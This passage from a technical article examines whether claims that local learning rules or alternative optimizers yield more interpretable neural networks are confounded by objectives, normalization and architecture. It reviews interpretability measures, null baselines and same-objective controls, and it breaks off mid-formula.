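# Hidden confounders in claims that alternative training algorithms yield more interpretable networks

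## What these claims compare, and what can confound them

A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts these weights. Nearly every network in practical use is trained with backpropagation, which computes how much each weight affects one overall error measure, the loss, by passing error derivatives backwards from the output through every layer. The resulting networks often perform well but are hard to understand. Interpretability research tries to establish what the parts of a trained network represent and how they combine to produce its output.

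Some researchers try to make networks more interpretable by changing how they are trained. They replace backpropagation with a rule closer to what synapses in the brain might do, or they alter the optimizer, and they report that the new network's units respond to cleaner, more recognizable concepts. But the two networks compared in each report usually differ in more than the rule or optimizer. A new rule tends to come with its own objective, way of presenting the data and normalization, and any of these could produce the cleaner units.

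### How the methods change weights

Backpropagation begins with a forward pass, in which each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function. The loss compares the output with the correct answer. The backward pass then assigns every unit an error signal δ, the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's summed input. To get δ for a hidden unit, add up the δs of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiply the total by the slope of the unit's own activation function. The weight from a sending unit with activity x to a receiving unit with error δ changes by

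Δw = −η · δ · x,

where η is the learning rate. As Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, explain, δ depends on activities and weights in all the layers downstream. A real synapse has no obvious access to those.

Hebbian learning needs no error signal. A weight grows when the units at both ends are active together: Δw = η · x · y, where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving units. These weights would grow without limit, so Oja's rule subtracts a decay term, giving Δw = η(xy − y²w). *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) builds on the observation that many classical local rules have this form, a low-order polynomial in the weight and the activities of the two units it connects. Montanari and colleagues show that, for a single linear unit, Oja's rule drives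 the weights towards the first principal component of the inputs, the direction in which they vary most. The rule therefore has an implicit objective. Its result also depends heavily on preprocessing, because if whitening has already given the inputs equal variance in every direction, the rule favours no direction over another.

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) refines Hebb's idea for neurons that communicate in brief pulses. A synapse strengthens when the receiving neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds after the sending neuron, and weakens when the order is reversed. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) gives the example of Diehl and Cook's spiking network, which reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with 6,400 excitatory neurons. That network also had lateral inhibition, through which an active neuron suppresses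 its neighbours, and adaptive thresholds, which make a frequently firing neuron harder to excite. Both mechanisms push neurons to respond to different inputs, and would partly do so under a different learning rule too.

In predictive coding, each layer has activity neurons and error neurons. The error neurons compute the mismatch between the layer's activity and the prediction from the layer above, and the activities adjust until the mismatches are small. Each weight then changes using only the activity at one end of the synapse and the error at the other, so the update is local, though errors spread between layers while the activities settle. Al Mubasher and Awad report proofs that, under restrictive assumptions, these updates equal the gradients of backpropagation. Where this equivalence holds, swapping one procedure for the other cannot make a network more interpretable, so any reported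 gain must have another cause.

The Forward-Forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Hinton, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, gives each layer its own objective: high "goodness" on positive (real) data and low goodness on negative (false) data. Goodness is usually the sum of the squared activities in the layer, and the layer's estimate that an input is real is

p(positive) = σ(Σy² − θ),

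where θ is a threshold and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the supervised version the first ten pixels of each image carry a code for its label. Positive examples have the right label and negative examples a wrong one, so the layers have no use for image features unrelated to the label. Each layer follows the gradient of its own goodness objective, and no derivative crosses from one layer to another.

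A modified optimizer is a much smaller departure because it keeps the objective and the backward pass and changes only how the gradient is used to update the weights. In the notation of Montanari and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent follows −∇E, the direction of steepest decrease, and a preconditioned version follows −M∇E, where the matrix M stretches some directions and shrinks others. Adam, the most widely used optimizer of this kind, in effect rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. As long as M is invertible, M∇E is zero exactly where ∇E is, so preconditioning by itself creates no new stationary points. It does change the path training takes, which may change which of the many available solutions it reaches.

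### Units, features and superposition

A unit is a single artificial neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network's activity represents, such as the presence of a cat. A network would be easiest to read if it had one unit per feature, and some real units come close. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes neurons in a vision model that respond cleanly to a curve at one orientation. The same model also had polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

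The blog post *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together stand for cat, 1 and 3 for chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it fires for both cats and chairs, so its activity alone does not show which is present. Three neurons form only three pairs, so the scheme represents no more concepts than giving each concept its own neuron would. But four neurons form six pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. This added capacity is the attraction of superposition, which *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines as the linear representation of more concepts than there are neurons.

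Concepts can interfere with each other when a network represents each one with a combination of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 might stand for cat, 1 and 3 for chair, 3 and 4 for boat, and 2 and 4 for lamp. A picture of a cat and a boat then activates all four neurons, and so does a picture of a chair and a lamp. The code works only if few concepts occur at once. A monosemantic unit avoids this problem by responding to one recognizable concept, and most claims about alternative training algorithms are that they produce more of these units.

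Ordinary backpropagation is a credible baseline for interpretability. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of plain fully connected layers inside it, are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained specifically to rewrite activity as a few active features at a time. A paper that assumes backpropagation's units are opaque may be claiming an improvement over a baseline that nobody measured.

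### Why local learning might help

Many of these claims rest on a reasonable hypothesis from neuroscience. Animal visual systems contain highly selective neurons, and those in later stages respond to more abstract properties. Hinton notes that there is no convincing evidence that the cortex explicitly propagates error derivatives. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) combine these observations in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They argue that selectivity in brains emerges from local, layer-wise learning, so algorithms that learn the same way should be more likely to produce selective units. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) provides some support for the weaker idea that local learning can build a hierarchy at all. It describes networks inspired by predictive coding that form rich, brain-like hierarchical representations with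 no gradients flowing between levels of the hierarchy.

The inference from brains is weakened, though, by the fact that a brain differs from an ordinary classifier in much more than its learning rule. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) lists anti-Hebbian decorrelation, which weakens the tendency of neurons to fire together, and divisive normalization, which scales each neuron's response by the activity around it, as canonical neural computations for shaping sparse representations. Either could account for part of the selectivity. Not all neurons are selective, either. Al Mubasher and Awad describe population coding, in which many neurons with broad, overlapping responses carry information jointly. The biological evidence makes the hypothesis worth testing, but it cannot isolate the contribution of local learning, because no brain that learns by backpropagation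 is available for comparison.

### What differs when "the algorithm" differs

The useful unit of comparison is the training recipe, meaning everything that defines a training run, including the update rule, objective, input encoding, normalization, architecture, regularization and tuning. Al Mubasher and Awad use a similar unit in their survey, which classifies combinations of architecture and learning method. Their comparison of learning mechanisms also shows how easily the objective changes along with the update rule. They pair backpropagation with a global supervised objective, Hebbian learning and STDP with a local or unsupervised one, and Forward-Forward with a local goodness objective.

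The table compares a Forward-Forward network with an ordinary classifier. The epoch counts (passes through the training data) and test errors are Hinton's figures for MNIST. The other rows are based on Hinton's supervised version and the usual design of a classifier.

| Part of the recipe | Forward-Forward network | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the error signal | Stays within each layer | Runs back through all layers |
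| Objective | High goodness on positive data and low on negative data, separately for each layer | One classification loss at the output |
| Place of the label | In the input pixels | In the target for the output |
| Negative data | Images with wrong labels | None |
| Normalization between layers | Divides the activity vector by its length | Not required |
| Choosing a class | Tries each label and keeps the one with the highest goodness | Takes the largest output |
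| Epochs | 60 | About 20 |
| Test error (a result) | 1.36% | About 1.4% |

Only the first row concerns the update rule. Six other choices change with it, although the two networks end up with almost the same test error. Some of these changes are hard to avoid. Hinton explains that without length normalization, the second layer could tell positive from negative data using only the length of the first layer's activity vector, without learning new features. This is a good reason to normalize, but any effect normalization has on the units still shouldn't be credited to the update rule.

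One algorithm name can cover several training recipes. Hinton also describes an unsupervised Forward-Forward network whose hidden layers learn without labels and whose negative examples are hybrids of two digit images. Another version, with local receptive fields, adds "peer normalization", which stops any unit from being extremely active or permanently inactive. This could easily affect a measure of how selectively units fire. Hinton also explores the opposite definition of goodness, under which positive data should produce low activity. There is little reason to expect all these versions of Forward-Forward to produce equally interpretable units.

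Other families of methods have the same problem. VisNet is a four-layer model of the visual system that learns by a Hebbian rule. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* describes an earlier extension that added opponent-colour inputs, several plasticity rules, and streams of Gabor and Haar wavelets (filters that pick out edges and patterns at different scales). Gabor filters respond to edges at particular orientations before any learning. If the units of such a model looked interpretable, the filters would be an obvious possible cause.

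### Claims about recipes and claims about rules

Two claims are easy to confuse. The recipe claim is that networks trained with one complete recipe are more interpretable than networks trained with another. The rule claim is that changing only the update rule makes networks more interpretable. Training with each recipe several times and measuring the results fairly is enough to establish the recipe claim. The rule claim also needs control arms, which are additional training runs that separate the effect of the update rule from the effects of the other differences between the recipes.

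The recipe claim can be true while the rule claim is false. Suppose a Forward-Forward network has more selective units than a classifier, and a third network, trained by backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective, has as many as the first. The recipe then does produce more selective units, but the update rule is not the cause. *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tosato et al., 2025) reports a similar result: the sparse activity pattern found under Forward-Forward can also emerge under backpropagation on the same objective.

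Researchers who compare networks with brains have faced the same problem. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) argues that if a network's resemblance to the brain comes from its architecture and objective, then other learning rules, or no training at all, should produce a comparable resemblance. The study compared four learning rules and an untrained network, using the same architecture, images and analysis. At high evaluation resolution, the untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the network trained with backpropagation did. Resemblance to a brain is not interpretability, but the same reasoning applies directly to claims that a learning rule makes networks more interpretable.

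A recipe claim is useful to someone who wants readable units and does not care where they come from, since they can use the recipe as it is. The problem arises when a paper demonstrates only the recipe claim but makes the rule claim in its title or abstract.

### Confounders and mechanisms

A confounder is a part of the recipe that differs between the compared networks and could itself produce the difference in interpretability. A mechanism is a step through which the update rule has its effect. Sparsity, the tendency of most units to stay silent on any given input, can be either. If a researcher adds lateral inhibition to a Hebbian network but not to the baseline, the resulting sparsity is a confounder. But if the Hebbian rule itself makes activity sparse, and sparse activity makes units easier to interpret, then sparsity is a mechanism. In that case, matching the two networks on sparsity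 would remove a real effect of the rule, and it would be wrong to conclude that the rule had no effect.

*A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) tests its theory on a single layer of 2,000 units trained on MNIST. After most weight updates, more than half of the examples in a batch had sparser activity than before, and this held for both positive and negative examples. A single layer has no other layers to send errors through, so the Forward-Forward update in this experiment is the ordinary gradient of the goodness objective, and backpropagation on that objective would make the same change. The sparsity must therefore come from the objective and the data, not from local learning.

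Even if the proposed mechanism is real, a simpler method may produce the same effect. An L1 penalty, which adds the summed size of the activations to the loss, makes activity sparse under plain backpropagation. If a classifier trained with this penalty had units as readable as those of a Forward-Forward network, nobody would need the new rule to get them. If the classifier became just as sparse but the groups of units responding to different classes overlapped, while under Forward-Forward they stayed apart, sparsity alone could not explain the difference. The update rule might still not be the cause, because the penalized network would also lack Forward-Forward's goodness objective and the label in its input.

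The distinction matters in practice because anyone can add an encoding, a penalty or an objective to a network that learns by backpropagation. If one of those is responsible for the gain, there is no need to give up backpropagation, and doing so can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy in a comparison that Al Mubasher and Awad cite. Weight Mirror, a related method that adjusts the feedback weights during training, came much closer, with 23.4% error against backpropagation's 22.9%. But it still sends errors back through the layers, so it is not the layer-by-layer local learning that the biological hypothesis is about.

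## Choosing an interpretability measure and checking it on null baselines

To find out which part of a training recipe made a network more interpretable, researchers need to measure interpretability, but the field has no standard measure. They can count silent units, match units to classes or labelled concepts, have a language model describe what a unit responds to, fit sparse autoencoders, or run studies with human participants. All of these scores can rise without anyone understanding the network better, and a new training recipe often changes the properties that raise them.

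### Activation sparsity

Sparsity is easy to measure because it needs no labels and no judgement about what a unit means. A common formula, which Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004, scores a list of n activities as

S = (√n − L1/L2)/(√n − 1),

where L1 is the sum of the absolute activities and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. When all n activities are equal, L1/L2 is √n and the score is 0. When only one unit is active, L1/L2 is 1 and the score is 1.

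Adding dead units, which never fire, raises the sparsity score S = (√n − L1/L2)/(√n − 1) without changing what a layer represents. For four units with activities (1, 1, 0, 0), L1 is 2 and L2 is √2, so L1/L2 is 1.414 and S = (2 − 1.414)/(2 − 1) = 0.586. With twelve dead units added, L1 and L2 stay the same, but √n rises from 2 to 4, and S becomes (4 − 1.414)/(4 − 1) = 0.862. Some training methods leave many more dead units than others, so a comparison should drop these units from every network before computing S and report how many were dropped.

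An untrained layer also scores above zero. Suppose a wide layer has random Gaussian weights, no biases, and rectified units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative. On any given image, about half the units will output zero, and the activities of the rest will follow the positive half of a bell curve. This makes L1/L2 about 0.564√n and S about 0.44, so a trained network that scores 0.5 is barely sparser than this untrained layer.

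S measures how few units are active at once if the list holds the activities of all units on one image, and how rarely a unit fires if the list holds that unit's activities on many images. A layer in which the same two units fire for every image would score as very sparse on the per-image version, even though its activities would carry almost no information about the image.

### Class selectivity

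Selectivity scores bring in some meaning by asking whether a unit prefers particular classes. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, use a version based on entropy, which measures how evenly a unit's activity spreads over the classes:

M = (Hmax − H)/Hmax,

where H is the entropy of the unit's activity across classes and Hmax is the entropy of a perfectly even spread. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. With 100 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them scores 0.5.

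Rare firing inflates this score. A unit that fires on a single image in the test set scores a perfect 1, whatever made it fire. One that fires equally on five images from five different classes still scores 0.65. So a training method that makes units fire less often can raise average selectivity without giving them clearer meaning. The problem is worst when the test set is small.

A constant offset has the opposite effect. Suppose a unit's average activity is 1 for cats and 0 for the other 99 classes, so it scores 1. Adding 1 to its activity on every image lowers the score to 0.0008, even though adjusting the next layer's biases can cancel the change and keep the network's function the same. Recipes with different normalization or activation functions can easily differ in such offsets.

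A class-based score can also misjudge whether a unit represents a single concept. A unit that detects stripes responds to zebras, tigers and deckchairs, so it scores poorly even though a person could describe it in one word. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that classes may be too coarse to capture textures and parts. A unit can also score well while responding to several unrelated things that appear in photographs of one class.

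### Overlap with labelled concepts

Using labelled concepts avoids some of these problems. The best-known method that does this comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). *Network Dissection* introduced Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

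The method applies to convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a map of its activity across the image. It first finds the activity level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations in the whole collection. It then enlarges each activity map to the resolution of the labels and marks the regions above that level. For every concept, it compares the marked regions M with the labelled regions L:

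IoU = (total area where M and L overlap)/(total area that M or L covers).

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04. They score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect.

That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. It is still well above chance, because marks unrelated to the concept would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

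They also compared the labels with human judgement, using AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. For the units that people could interpret in the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden has too few concepts for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and a unit that responds to something outside its vocabulary gets no credit. A training method that produced pen-stroke detectors would therefore score badly, even if people could easily interpret them.

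Bau and colleagues then tested whether individual units were more interpretable than other directions in the layer's activity. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. But rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

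Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and hold the same information while one has five times as many unique detectors, so the number of detectors partly measures how well features line up with individual units. Units can be more interpretable than a random rotation of them without being the most interpretable basis. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most, are significantly more interpretable than its neurons.

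The experiments on ordinary training choices are the most useful part of *Network Dissection* for judging new training algorithms. Every network in the table was trained by backpropagation.

| Change to AlexNet | Effect on detectors in the last convolutional layer | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, but three new random initializations | Similar numbers | About 50.0% each |
| Dropout removed | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors | 49.2% |
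| Batch normalization added to every convolutional layer | Significantly fewer | 50.5% |
| Last convolutional layer widened from 256 to 768 units, with average pooling in place of the fully connected layers | Many more | About 0.5 points below the standard network |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and batch normalization rescales each unit's activity using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Neither is usually considered a new learning algorithm. Since the method sets a separate activity threshold for each unit, rescaling a trained network's units would leave their scores unchanged. Batch normalization must therefore have changed what the units learned. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its features away from individual units during training, but they did not test this.

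The width experiment is also confounded, because the wider network lacked fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues widened the earlier layers too and found more detectors there, which makes width a likely cause but does not isolate its effect. Widening from 768 units to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

Other ordinary choices also affected the score. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Training time mattered too, since object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 of the standard network's 300,000 training steps. The ranking of networks also depends on how detectors are counted. ResNet, a much deeper network, had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most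 relative to the number of units in its layer.

If a paper compared a new local rule without batch normalization to a backpropagation baseline that used it, this measure would be biased toward the new rule. Three repeat runs would not reveal the bias, because all three would share it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A fixed vocabulary like Broden's leaves out many concepts. A more flexible approach is to give a language model the images or texts that activate a unit most strongly and ask it for a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which new examples will activate the unit, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions.

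The measured accuracy of a neuron's description depends heavily on the comparison passages. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large open language model. Their descriptions let a judge model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was random text. But even an overly broad description can rule out random text. If a neuron fires on the names of rivers in Colorado, the description "American geography" will distinguish its passages from most random ones, but not from passages about Texas.

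Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. They removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also had a model write new text from the description that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A vague description would be much less likely to pass these tests.

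Strong activations are also the easiest to describe. A description that fits a unit's top twenty images may be wrong about the other thousand that activate it more weakly. When GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the most confident ones had high error rates, and the concepts they named had little or no causal effect through those neurons. A better describing model can also raise the scores of every network. The networks being compared need the same describing model, instructions and number of examples per unit, with the examples drawn from the same range of activation strengths.

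### Sparse autoencoder statistics

Sparse autoencoders can find readable features that a unit-level score would miss, because they do not assume that each feature corresponds to a single unit. Three statistics are common: L0, the average number of features active at once; the fraction of dead features, which almost never activate; and the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activity and the autoencoder's copy of it. People often take a lower L0 to mean that the original network is less entangled.

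All three depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. In the TopK type, the researcher sets L0 directly by keeping only the k most active features. Another common type minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where x is the original activity, x̂ is its reconstruction, f is the list of feature activities and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. If a network's activities are twice as large, the error term can grow fourfold while the penalty only doubles. The same λ is then effectively half as strong, and the autoencoder will tend to use more features. Methods that act on the size of activity, as Forward-Forward does, can shift L0 in this way. Rescaling every network's activity to the same average size before fitting the autoencoder removes this particular effect.

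Dead features are also ambiguous. They may mean that the network represents fewer things, or only that the autoencoder trained badly.

### When the measures disagree

The topographic-training study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. Ranka and colleagues arranged a network's units on an imaginary grid and added a penalty for differences between neighbours:

L = L_classification + α Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

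where the sum runs over neighbouring units, wᵢ and wⱼ are their weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The network still learns by backpropagation, so this is a change of objective, not of update rule. They trained small vision transformers on 100 classes of photographs, with α at 0, 0.1 and 1, three times each.

They then tested whether the units most responsive to a class also had the most influence on the network's output. For each of 20 classes, they picked the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied the activity of these units from an image of the class into the network while it processed a different image, and measured how much its output changed. They repeated this with 16 random units.

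With the strongest penalty, the selected units had 2.79 times the effect of the random ones, which is the figure given in the abstract. The ratio was already 1.68 in the network trained without the penalty, so topographic training raised it by 66%. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than a reader of the abstract would expect. The selectivity of individual neurons barely changed, from 0.234 without the penalty to 0.236 with it. A unit that responded equally to 34 of the 100 classes would score about the same.

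Ranka and colleagues conclude that the training organizes groups of neurons without making single neurons clearer, and that neuron-level scores miss this kind of gain. The first claim is plausible, but their data give little reason to think the grid is responsible. They chose the 16 units by activity, not by position. At α = 1, these units were only 6.1% closer together than in the untreated network. At α = 0.1, they were not measurably closer, yet the ratio had already risen to 2.27, so something other than spatial clustering must account for at least that part of the increase.

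It is also unclear how much the higher ratio helps anyone understand the network. Knowing which 16 units matter for a class narrows the search, but someone still has to work out what those units represent. And the ratio depends on more than the penalty. A smaller transformer with four layers never exceeded 1.42, which is lower than the larger network's ratio without topographic training.

The autoencoder results are harder to use. L0 fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of dead features rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. But Ranka and colleagues describe a TopK autoencoder with k = 32, which can have at most 32 features active at once, so these numbers must come from another setup, in which most features were active most of the time. Accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 59.6%, and differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in L0 across the nine networks. Ranka and colleagues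 call the result suggestive and say that a comparison at matched accuracy would be needed to settle it.

### Tests with people

If interpretability means that people can understand something, the most direct way to measure it is to test people. In a common test, participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then see two new images and try to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used this test to check an automated score.

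In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments of this kind, comparing neurons with features from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns that can only add to each other. For each of 80 neurons per network, they fitted ten such patterns to the layer's activity on the 300 images that activated the neuron most, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. Each participant judged only neurons or only dictionary features.

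In the first experiment, on the image classifier ResNet50, people were right 78.8% of the time for neurons and 83.5% for dictionary features. But Colin and colleagues noticed that people could often succeed without identifying what a unit responded to. For example, if all the strongly activating images showed fish and all the others showed monkeys, participants could pick the fish without knowing whether the unit responded to scales, water or something else.

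In the second experiment, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. Accuracy fell to 76.2% for neurons and was 85.1% for dictionary features, so the gap almost doubled, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. The researchers say the control was only partly successful, so some of the remaining accuracy probably still comes from recognizing categories. This matters for comparing training methods, because a method that makes units more class-selective also makes it easier to guess from the category.

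The third experiment repeated the controlled test on VGG16, an older classifier. People scored 77.1% on its neurons and 81.5% on its dictionary features. The two networks are about equally interpretable when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 is clearly ahead when judged by dictionary features. Colin and colleagues' explanation is that ResNet50 spreads its features over more neurons, so looking at neurons one by one makes it seem less interpretable than it is. They applied Hoyer's formula to the weights that each dictionary feature places on the neurons, where a score near 1 means that a feature is almost a single neuron. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 averaged 0.45.

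A new training algorithm could likewise align existing features with individual units without changing the features themselves. It would then do better on every neuron-level measure, which helps someone who wants to read neurons directly but makes little difference to someone who was going to fit a dictionary anyway. Reporting results for both neurons and dictionary features can distinguish this case from one in which the features themselves have improved.

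Human tests also leave out part of what people mean by understanding, because recognizing that two images go together is easier than explaining why. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people can predict where in a new image a feature will be active, and whether they can name the feature.

### Null baselines

Each of these measures would take some value even if training had taught the network nothing interpretable. A null baseline measures that value, which is rarely zero and differs between training recipes. Four kinds of null baseline are useful because each removes something different.

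An untrained network has random weights but keeps the architecture, normalization and input encoding, so its score is what these produce without learning. Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet in their comparison for this reason. The same baseline is useful in the human test. Guessing scores 50%, but an untrained network might score higher because some of its units will respond to brightness or colour, which people can see.

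The need for this baseline is clearest with sparse autoencoders. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from its data, yet an autoencoder fitted to its activity can produce features that look interpretable. One explanation is that the input data already contain many overlapping features and a random network largely preserves them. In a language model, for example, every word enters as its own vector, and even random layers tend to keep different words apart, so an autoencoder can recover a readable feature for the word "Colorado" from an untrained network. Another explanation is that random networks add superposition of their own. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual summary scores often can't show whether a given autoencoder has found any of them.

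Rotating the basis keeps the trained network and all its information but mixes the units. If the score stays about the same after rotation, it isn't evidence about the individual units and shouldn't be used to claim that they are monosemantic. A sharp drop, as in AlexNet, shows that the units do matter. Scores can vary by chance between random rotations, so Zhou and colleagues repeated theirs ten times on each of two networks.

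The simplest baseline, and probably the easiest to forget, is to score the raw input values as if they were units. In supervised Forward-Forward, each of the ten label pixels is active for exactly one class when the label is correct, so it has a class selectivity of 1 before any learning. A hidden unit that copies one of these pixels will also score 1.

There are two ways to use shuffled labels as a baseline. The first keeps the trained network and shuffles the class or concept labels only when computing the score, which takes little compute. This shows how high the score gets by chance, which can be surprisingly high for units that rarely fire or when the method picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts. The unit that fires on a single image would still have a selectivity of 1 after any amount of shuffling. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels, which takes much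 more compute. Large networks can memorize such labels, so training still succeeds even though the labels are unrelated to the content of the images. If the new network's units look as interpretable as the original's, the real labels did not make the original units interpretable.

Each training recipe needs its own null baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained with a local learning rule has a selectivity of 0.60 and one trained with backpropagation has 0.45, while their untrained versions score 0.55 and 0.30. Training then added 0.05 under the local rule and 0.15 under backpropagation, so the local network's advantage was there before training. It is best to report all four scores and not just the gains, since a gain of 0.05 near the top of a scale may be harder to achieve than a gain of 0.15 near the bottom. The V1 comparison described earlier would have looked quite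 different without its untrained network.

### How interpretable ordinary networks already are

Null baselines give a lower bound for comparison, but a claim of improvement also needs a fair estimate of how interpretable networks are after ordinary training. Work from late 2026 suggests that they may be considerably more interpretable than many researchers assumed.

Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines,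 counts as having one job. Counting the two poles separately also raises the first figure, because a neuron with a different meaning on each side can still count as two poles with one job each.

An earlier automated study, which Cammarata began at OpenAI and which was published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between that figure and 90% reflects newer models, better tools and a different definition of "interpretable", but we can't tell from the two numbers how much each contributed.

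The essay also describes a more controlled result on InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much early interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Better tools alone can't explain this, because retraining the original architecture still gave messy deep layers. If the finding holds up with independent raters, the architectural changes produced a larger gain than most of those claimed for new learning rules, without using a new learning rule.

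*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a related conclusion by examining what neurons do to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic, because a neuron can contribute unrelated concepts at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is confusing if we look only at the texts that activate it, but quite simple if we look at its output. The choice between inputs and outputs can thus change a neuron's apparent interpretability without any change to the network.

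The sparsity evidence points in the same direction. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This fits the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models and found that the result depends on whether one measures the share or the number of neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser by share but harder to read, since a person tracing a prediction has to examine more neurons.

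These results don't quite contradict the human tests, in which dictionary features beat neurons. Colin and colleagues studied two older image classifiers, while most of the recent work concerns language models. A neuron's main role can also be clear even if the neuron is less coherent than a feature fitted specifically for coherence. But the recent estimates rely heavily on judgements by researchers or AI models about what counts as one concept, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

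These results also don't show that a small digit classifier trained by backpropagation has clean neurons. But the InceptionV1 result means that the choice of baseline architecture can decide the outcome of a comparison. A researcher who compared a new learning rule with the original InceptionV1 could report a large gain in the last layer, even though backpropagation on an improved architecture would have left almost no room for improvement.

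## Separating the update rule from the training objective

A stronger baseline architecture leaves less room for a new learning rule to look good, but it can't show whether the rule caused whatever gain remains. The most direct way to find out is to train the same network on the new method's objective, but by backpropagation. This same-objective control has its objective in common with the new method and its update rule in common with the ordinary network, so it splits the gap between them into two parts:

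score(new rule, new objective) − score(backpropagation, ordinary objective)
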